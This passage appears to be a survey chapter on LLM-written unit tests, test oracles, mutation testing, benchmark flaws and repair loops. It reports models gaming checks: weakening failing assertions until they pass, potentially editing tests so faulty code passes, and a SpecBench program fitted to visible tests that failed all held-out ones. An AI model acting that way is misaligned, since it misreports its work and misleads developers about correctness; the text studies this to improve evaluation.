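In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) divide a test into a prefix, which sets up the input and runs the code, and a test oracle, which checks the result. In the median example, the prefix is the call `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` and the oracle is `== 2.5`. Inventing inputs is easy, but the tester must also find the right result for each input without a correct program to calculate it, which is called the test oracle problem.

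One way to write a test is to run the code and copy its output as the expected result. For the original median function, this gives `median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3`, which passes now but will fail once somebody fixes the bug. Copied results can detect later changes in a program that already works, but they can't show that a new program is correct.

The other option is to work out the expected result from a description of the task. The model may then misread the description in the same way as when it wrote the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that if a model wrote the description from faulty code, the description can contain the same fault. A test can also be too strict. If a function sorts objects and two of them are equal, either order may be acceptable, but a test that accepts only one order rejects a correct program that produces the other.

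Small models often get the expected result wrong when they write tests, and each error can cause a correct program to be rejected. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models write tests for 114 contest problems and compared the expected results with the output of three accepted programs. On inputs where all three programs agreed, the expected results matched 27.8% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 50.1% of the time for a newer 9-billion-parameter model. Larger models should do better, but the results for contest problems are hard to calculate without running code.

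Running one accepted program to get the expected results is more reliable, but only for valid inputs. A median function can reasonably crash on an empty list or return nothing, so neither behaviour is a useful standard for other programs. In the same study, adding altered inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs that the tests detected by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points. After Liang and colleagues removed tests on which the accepted programs disagreed, the gains fell to 2.1 and 2.2 points. Two reviewers judged about 94% of a sample of the removed inputs to be invalid.

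Bad tests can undermine a repair loop. Reflexion, which revises programs using tests the model wrote itself, lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. The loop submits a program once it passes these tests, but 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Of the programs that failed, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this second kind of error less serious, because the model may identify the test as wrong and keep its program.

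Model-written tests can be useful feedback even for strong first drafts. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model revised its repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, using tests that a trained model had written. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.6% to 70.9%. Another version received feedback from the benchmark's real tests during training but used the same model-written tests afterward, and its share rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that incorrect tests sometimes reward a revision that doesn't fix the bug.

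### Choosing programs and tests that agree

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, found a way to use model-written tests without trusting any single one. A model writes many programs and many tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

number of programs × number of tests they pass.

The system returns a program from the group with the highest score.

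Suppose a model writes six median functions and five tests. Four tests correctly expect medians of 2 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5], 1.5 for [1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. The fifth wrongly expects 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2].

| What the programs do with an even list | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two middle values | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Return the upper middle value | 2 | 3 | 6 |
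| Average two values but forget to sort | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The correct group wins even though one test is wrong. This works because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways.

The method fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If four programs returned the upper middle value and only two averaged the middle values, the wrong group would win by 12 to 8. In a real example, an ambiguous instruction said to sort a list differently depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up the whole list, three added only the two values, and the incorrect group of four won. For 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, one of the weaker models wrote a correct program, but it was not in the top group.

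CodeT raised the HumanEval score of the strongest Codex model from 47.0% to 65.8%, using 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem. A simpler method ran the programs on the same inputs and chose the largest group with identical outputs, ignoring the tests' expected results. It scored 55.1%. Agreement among programs therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19 points, and the expected results seem to account for most of the rest.

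Better tests helped weaker models considerably. On MBPP, a small model called InCoder scored 34.4% with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from the strongest Codex model. Researchers still use CodeT for comparison, but it can take a lot of computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reduced the maximum number of tests from 500 to 100 on a benchmark with longer problems. CodeT only chooses among existing programs, so it can't help if all of them are wrong.

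### Mutation testing and the self-repair trap

A test may run without errors yet fail to detect a fault. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults by making small changes to a program, one at a time, and running the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

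The table shows four mutants (altered versions) of the repaired median function, each run on [4, 1, 3, 2], for which the correct result is 2.5. The last three columns show how three assertions perform.

| Change | Result | `== 2.5` | `> 0` | `is not None` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `== 1` becomes `== 0` | 3 | Killed | Survives | Survives |
| `mid - 1` becomes `mid + 1` | 3.5 | Killed | Survives | Survives |
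| `+` becomes `-` | −0.5 | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| `/ 2` becomes `* 2` | 10 | Killed | Survives | Survives |

All three assertions pass on the correct function, but the first kills four mutants, the second kills one and the third kills none. A perfect score isn't always possible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original function, such as one that replaces `% 2 == 1` with `% 2 > 0`.

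In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) used mutation testing to study what happens when a model repairs its own assertions. They took 500 tests from 38 Java projects, removed an assertion from each and had models write a replacement. They treated the existing program as correct, so any assertion that failed on it counted as wrong.

One of their examples tests whether a connection manager has stored a new connection. The model's first assertion correctly required a count of 1 but looked up the wrong name, so it failed. The model then required only a count above 0, which also failed, and finally required only that the connection manager existed. This last assertion passed, but it would miss almost any fault in the counting. The self-repair trap is the tendency to weaken a failing assertion until it passes instead of correcting it.

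The table compares three methods. The first asks the model for an assertion once. ChatAssert repairs failing assertions over several rounds. DCAware, Li and colleagues' own method, gives the model more of the relevant code and lets it look up values in the running program before it writes the assertion, but makes no repairs. The mutant columns show mutants killed as a percentage of those killed by the original human-written assertions.

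| Model and method | Assertions that passed | Mutants killed, shared cases | Mutants killed, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, one attempt | 55.0 | 92.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, DCAware | 80.8 | 93.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 61.4 | 91.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert | 73.2 | 86.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, DCAware | 88.2 | 92.8 | 78.2 |

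Every method produced a passing assertion in 152 cases for Qwen and 183 for GPT-5-mini. In these shared cases, ChatAssert's assertions killed about five percentage points fewer mutants than assertions written in one attempt. That difference understates the loss, because some mutants crash a test before it reaches the assertion. Even `assertTrue(true)`, which checks nothing, scored 39.8% on the Qwen cases. Above that baseline, ChatAssert's assertions killed about 10% fewer mutants than the one-attempt assertions.

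Repair still helped overall. Across all the cases suitable for mutation testing, ChatAssert killed more mutants than a single attempt did, because an assertion that fails on the original program scores zero.

The evidence for the trap is also fairly indirect. ChatAssert differs from a single attempt in other ways, such as using retrieved examples, so repair may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues also found that assertions that first passed in later rounds were weaker, but this may be because those rounds contain the harder cases. A cleaner experiment would compare the mutation scores of the same assertions before and after repair, though an assertion that fails on the correct program has no meaningful score before repair.

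Chu and colleagues reviewed 178 publications and found that repair helps tests compile and run, but has mixed effects on whether their expected results are correct and how well they detect faults.

The risk is greater when the model can edit both the program and its tests. Given the failure report for the original median function, the model could change `== 2.5` to `> 0` in the test, and the faulty function would pass. The tests should therefore stay fixed during repair, like the specification of a verified program.

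Surviving mutants can also serve as feedback for writing better tests. Wang, Li and Zhi (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation*, describe a case where this feedback raised the mutation score from 0.40 to 0.75, but the new tests still missed the real bug. A Java library was putting quotation marks around a single backslash, and the mutants were small local changes that didn't resemble this mistake. Their system, KITE, plants bugs based on real past bugs and has the language model write tests that catch them. Its tests detected 72.7% of 172 real bugs, compared with 52.3% for tests guided by ordinary mutants.

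Feedback about missed faults probably helps only if it reveals something about those faults. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a model learned which of its test inputs had exposed which faulty programs, identified only by anonymous labels. Shuffling the labels hardly changed the results. The model did between 0.5 points worse and 2.0 points better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and the 2.0-point advantage disappeared after an adjustment for the number of usable tests.

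## How much a passing test suite shows

When a revision loop stops, the program has passed every test, and the builder wants to know how often it will fail in use. There is a simple answer if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will meet. If a defect shows on a share *p* of inputs, *n* independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A defect that shows on 1% of inputs therefore gets past 100 tests with probability 0.37, and past 300 tests with probability 0.05.

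Setting the same formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1% at 95% confidence, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests. Even if the two tests of the median function in the previous section had been chosen at random, they would only rule out failure rates above 78%.

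Few test suites are random samples of real use, though. The faulty median function would pass 300 tests on lists of odd length and still fail on most lists of even length. But one well-chosen test can be as useful as thousands of random ones. If a calendar program fails only on 29 February, it takes about 4,400 random dates to have a 95% chance of finding the bug, but a programmer who thinks of leap years can find it with one. If attackers can choose the input, a bug matters even if ordinary users would rarely trigger it.

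A revision loop breaks the assumption in another way, because it keeps revising the program until the tests pass. Suppose a model writes ten programs, each wrong on a different 1% of inputs. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The 3/*n* limit applies only to held-out tests, which play no part in writing or choosing the program.

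The tests also have to run properly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early repair experiment on the PHP interpreter in which the altered interpreter was used in checking whether it passed its own tests.

### Wrong programs that pass

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how much incorrect code a small test suite can miss. Their system, EvalPlus, added tests to HumanEval's short Python problems, raising the average per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs, a program altered them to make many more, and each problem's reference solution supplied the expected results. Across 26 models, the share of problems solved fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT overtook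 it on the expanded tests.

In one problem, the function had to return the elements shared by two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep the order. The original tests missed this bug, but using [6, 8, 1] as both lists revealed it.

Liu and colleagues also made a version with about 16 tests per problem instead of 764, and it was nearly as good at detecting wrong programs. They kept the tests that reached different parts of the code, caught different bugs deliberately added to correct programs, or caught wrong programs written by other models. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

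Those models are now very old, but benchmarks built from real software have the same weakness. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, the 500 bug reports that earlier experiments used, and found that 92 of 584 passing patches (proposed code changes) were wrong, or 15.7%. These patches came only from the 26 tasks where the new tests had exposed a weakness, so 15.7% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark.

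*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to change how the function `escape` rewrites special characters, and the tests check that function's output. A second function, `urlize`, processes this output and needs a matching change. A patch without the matching change passes every test, because none of them runs `urlize` on the new output.

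In a revision loop, accepting a faulty program also ends the feedback that could have led to a fix. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, studied this with 31 programming tasks that required code to both work and resist attack. The loop had access to tests for some kinds of behaviour and attack, while tests for others stayed hidden until the end. The study used five models, none of them at the frontier, and allowed at most two revisions per program. The table covers 465 runs for each method.

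| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description, then full logs of failed tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Description, then a short selection of failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |
| Description and all visible tests from the start | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |

With only the description, 201 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests, compared with 310 to 316 under the methods that also showed the model the tests. But passing the visible tests was weaker evidence that a program was correct when the model had seen them. This may be partly a selection effect, since the programs that passed with the description alone were probably for easier tasks. With only 31 tasks, none of the study's adjusted comparisons was statistically significant.

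The limit on feedback is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote 55 programs for one group of 11 tasks with the visible tests in its prompt. All 55 first drafts passed those tests, so the loop never triggered a revision, but ten of them failed hidden tests, five on security and five on ordinary behaviour. (The study's text mentions five failures, but its results table implies ten.) In the earlier formula, *r* was 0 for these programs, so clearer error messages or more rounds could not have helped without different tests.

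### Correct programs that fail

Before SWE-bench Verified was released in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review every task to screen out unfair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

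In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the report, so a solution that uses another name fails before any test checks what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single problem in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests check all three problems that the original change fixed.

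The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the true share could be higher, though it is probably far below 59%.

A faulty test does harm only when somebody writes a correct program that it rejects, which may happen less often than the audit suggests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had the maintainers of three projects review patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. They found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. That is a small sample. The models METR tested were also mostly weaker than current ones, so many of their patches probably failed because they were wrong. As models improve, faulty tests will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

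Over-strict tests are less harmful in a revision loop than in a benchmark where the model has no access to them. A model given the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" can add a function with that name. A test with a wrong expected result is more harmful, because the model can pass it only by breaking a correct program.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. If a program passes a test that a correct solution would normally fail, the model that wrote it may have seen the answer.

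OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. This time the engineers also looked for tests that were too weak, and named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. An automated review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%, so agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

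### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass all its tests and still be a bad addition to a project. In METR's main experiment, maintainers reviewed patches from five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Their verdicts were fairly noisy, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches.

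Some of the rejected patches passed the tests even though they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. The models also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor normally would.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, turns the maintainers' standards into grading rules. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how the first version worked. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Ordinary tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. The other checks cover things that ordinary tests miss:

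- The agent has to write tests of its own, and these must fail on the old code. This is like mutation testing with one mutant, the original bug.
- The change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how much it alters.
- A language model grades readability and fit with the rest of the project.

A good solution can fail the reference tests only because its function names differ from those in the tests. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, but the verdict then depends on that model's judgement.

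One task asks for a single function that handles all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output doesn't reveal the difference. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the message will be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

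Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more of these blocking criteria, and more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if a request describes a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. A change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so a score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share that meets every blocking criterion is at least as high as the score.

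The fact that a human merged code doesn't prove it is correct either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted, and Cognition often found edge cases in its reviews that the accepted change had missed. One audit found a security hole in the project's own code.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

A coding agent's score on the tests it can run may overstate how good its program is. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this overstatement.

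The benchmark has 30 tasks, each to build a whole system. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The main measure is

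gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. The first revised a single version each time. The second did the same but kept the version with the highest visible score, and the third could branch in several directions from the best version so far.

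Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no held-out ones.

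Size explains only part of this. The line Zhao and colleagues fitted to the larger gaps rises 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, but it fits loosely (R² = 0.21). Tasks over 25,000 lines also had only about one visible test per thousand lines of reference code, compared with about ten for tasks under 10,000 lines. The gap might have grown much less if larger systems had come with proportionally more tests.

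The gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst cases often became worse as the search went on. An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, found a similar pattern when models tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the tasks had a program that ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training of the full model that used it. After 100 steps, the figure was 57.8%.

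#### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Some of the gap clearly fits that definition, though deliberate fitting to the visible tests was rare. In one run, the search chose a program written to fit the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests, over a genuine attempt at the task that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

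Most of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes. The most common failure on the database task was writing each feature as a separate piece of code that couldn't share information with the others. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and an honest programmer who is short of time or skill can make the same mistake.

The held-out tests are also harder, which would probably produce some gap by itself. If each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations where it is needed, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs five features passes only 77% of the time. This 18-point gap would appear even if the agent never saw a test.

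Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, and nobody tuned it to SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The visible tests cover only features of valid programs, but about a fifth of the held-out tests for this task check whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. So, at least for this task, a gap above zero is not evidence of gaming. But agents that searched against the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points, and harder held-out tests probably don't explain all of that.

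Zhao and colleagues also showed agents some tests that combined features, while keeping the held-out tests the same. This should have closed most of the gap if the agents were able to write a sound program but had lacked a reason to. On one database task, the gap did shrink, from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The agents apparently found those systems hard to build, regardless of which tests they saw.

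The program is useless to someone who needs a working database, whatever the reason it fails, but the right response depends on the reason. If the agent can do the work but lacks information, more varied visible tests help. If the task is too hard, the builder needs a stronger model or a smaller task. If the agent deliberately fitted the program to the tests, somebody needs to read the code. Held-out tests can show that there is a problem but not which of these caused it, and they work only while they stay outside the feedback loop. If the loop sends a program back because it failed a held-out test, that test becomes a visible one, and the builder needs new tests to judge the next version.

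## What to tell the model and when to stop revising

Even with a perfect checker, the model still has to fix the draft, and *q* in the earlier formula is its chance of succeeding. When *q* is low, the feedback may be poor or the model may be failing to use it, and most experiments can't separate the two causes.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, made the feedback correct and complete, so that any failure came from the model. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a simple program can check. In 480 tasks, the text had to contain an exact number of words and keep certain phrases. Another 480 required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The last 480 set the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence. After each draft, the program listed everything still to fix, such as how many words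 to add or delete. The model could revise each text up to eight times.

Average success across the three groups ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven of the models solved.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, 4 revisions | Exact length, 8 revisions | Required words, 8 revisions | Sentence rules, 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
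| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 77.0 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Almost every first draft missed the exact length required, so nearly all the differences between models arose during revision. These differences remained when models started from identical drafts. On the same set of drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points in six such comparisons, although it is an old and fairly small model.

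Some models barely respond to requests to change the length of their text. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for any request between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few.

Failed runs also tended to repeat themselves. Depending on the task group, 79% to 90% repeated an earlier draft exactly, and 49% to 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. On exact length, runs with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from the target. Repetition is therefore a useful warning sign, though this doesn't show that it causes failure.

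When a model was stuck repeating itself, deleting the earlier conversation but keeping the current draft and feedback often stopped the repetition without solving the task. In a selected group of stuck runs on an exact-length task, the deletion made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next attempt, but raised final success by only 11 points, to 21.7%. With some other models and tasks, it made repetition more likely.

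The size of the gaps probably doesn't carry over to facts, proofs and code. Models read text as word pieces, which makes counting words unusually awkward, and developers train them much more heavily on code than on hitting a word count. The feedback also differs. "Delete seven words" describes nearly the whole repair, but Lean's error message shows where a proof failed without showing which argument would work, and a fact-checker's verdict may be wrong.

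The repetition seems to carry over, since the untrained Llama models in the RLEF experiment also resubmitted the same faulty program. The broader lesson that a model's first drafts are a poor guide to how well it revises also seems to carry over, so a builder has to measure *q* for the model and task at hand.

### Models that keep a wrong answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 mini was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the model could try again for up to ten rounds.

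Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by using all the feedback. Another model classified the reasons why Claude 3.7 never got some questions right. Depending on the dataset and version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not taking in clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to problems with the feedback.

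The study calls this resistance, which may be too strong a word, because a model can understand a hint and still be unable to do the mathematics. No model got above 20% on multiplication with deliberately unfamiliar rules, although the feedback there was also imperfect.

Some failures, though, did come from repeating rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, Llama 4 Maverick scored about 86% after ten rounds in which it was told only that its answer was wrong. A model that never repeated a rejected option would have answered every question correctly within four attempts per question. Detailed feedback raised the score to 96.5%.

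A program can keep the model from repeating rejected answers. In one variant, the model wrote 25 answers per round and the program discarded any that the checker had already rejected. This helped more than making the model's output more random, but scores still fell short of the target. Discarding answers this way is safe only when the checker's rejections are reliable, because wrongly rejecting the right answer once would rule it out for good. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing an unsolved question to another model may help more than another round with the same one.

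### From "wrong" to a suggested fix

A checker can report only that a draft failed, or it can point to the first error, list every error or suggest a repair. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested several of these kinds of feedback on GPT-4, now a very old model. An exact checker judged each answer, and the model had up to 15 rounds and could see all its earlier attempts. In the last two columns of the table, the model saw no failed attempts or feedback, and the checker looked for a correct answer among 15 or 25 fresh ones. Each task had 100 problems, and the figures are percentages solved.

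| Task | One answer | Told only "wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld (plan how to restack blocks) | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. This conclusion fits the results on three of the tasks but not on ordinary Blocksworld, where pointing to the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

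One likely reason that locating the first error helps with planning is that a plan runs in order. If the fifth action is impossible, the first four may still be fine, and the model knows where to resume. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, changing one point to remove a clash can easily create another, so knowing where a clash is tells the model little about the full solution. Disguising the names in Blocksworld removed the benefit, so the model also has to understand the problem well enough to use the location. Listing all the errors was never better than listing only the first, though the differences are small.

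For small coding bugs, earlier experiments also found little difference between showing the model test output and telling it only whether its code passed. An accurate explanation of the bug can help considerably more. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), 16 programmers explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failing programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%.

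Only 2 of the 80 explanations from programmers contained code or pseudocode, so the programmers weren't just supplying the answer. Their explanations were clearly inaccurate in 7 of 80 cases, compared with 32 of 80 for GPT-4. The programmers also suggested large changes slightly more often and sometimes admitted they were unsure.

Asking the model itself to diagnose the error can still help. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to work out what the error meant, find the cause and then fix it. Over two rounds of repair on HumanEval, this raised its score by 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 for a prompt that only gave the error. Some of the difference may be noise, because the starting scores varied by three points between runs.

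Correct feedback can still be useless. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit code for drawings, attributes some failures to accurate comments that were vague or incomplete, or that left out part of the original request. It recommends that feedback locate the problem, state the required change and cover everything that needs fixing.

Feedback on the faulty median function could tell the model that the function returned 3 instead of 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2], that it passed the test on an odd list, and that its behaviour on odd lists must not change. For a factual claim, the feedback should quote the conflicting passage and give its date. It is safest to suggest a specific fix only when the checker has found support for it, such as a number in a trusted source. The message should also say that the model must not change the tests, or it may weaken them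 instead of fixing the code.

### Repairing a draft or starting again

Repair is worthwhile only if it beats fresh sampling with the same amount of compute. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates three assumptions that builders often make together: that seeing the failed code helps, that test results help further, and that a guided retry beats a fresh attempt.

Olausson and colleagues made the best-known early comparison between repairing programs and writing new ones, using programming-contest problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each up to ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh ones. Starting from several different programs was therefore more useful than repairing the same one many times. The effects of the two methods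 are also hard to separate, because the problems a model can repair easily are often ones it could solve with another fresh attempt.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested the three assumptions on small Qwen coding models. After a failure, the model had up to eight retries, all of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of 378 short Python problems solved.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
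|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and "incorrect" | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the two smaller models, seeing the failed program hurt more than the test output helped. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over. Writing a diagnosis first weakened the effect but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting over. The harm was smaller for models with better first drafts, presumably because those drafts were closer to a solution.

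Arimbur's results with larger models are more favourable to repair. With five attempts per problem on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% by repairing and 90.9% with fresh programs. Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% and 86.0%, and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Only Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh programs (79.9% against 76.8%). Each gap amounts to a handful of problems, and the fresh programs were generated with a more random setting than the repairs.

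Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh sampling, but this comparison seems unfair because the repair loop stopped when a program passed, while the fresh-sampling run apparently wrote five programs for every problem. For Qwen3 32B, stopping at the first passing program would have cut the fresh-sampling total from 223,000 tokens to roughly 60,000, compared with 102,000 for repair.

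For models that haven't been trained to use feedback, it often makes little difference whether they repair an answer or start again, though small models should usually start again. Repair makes more sense for models trained to use feedback, as in the RLEF experiment.

How often a model repairs its code also depends on the type of error. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result.

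### Repair against sampling on 1,990 Lean theorems

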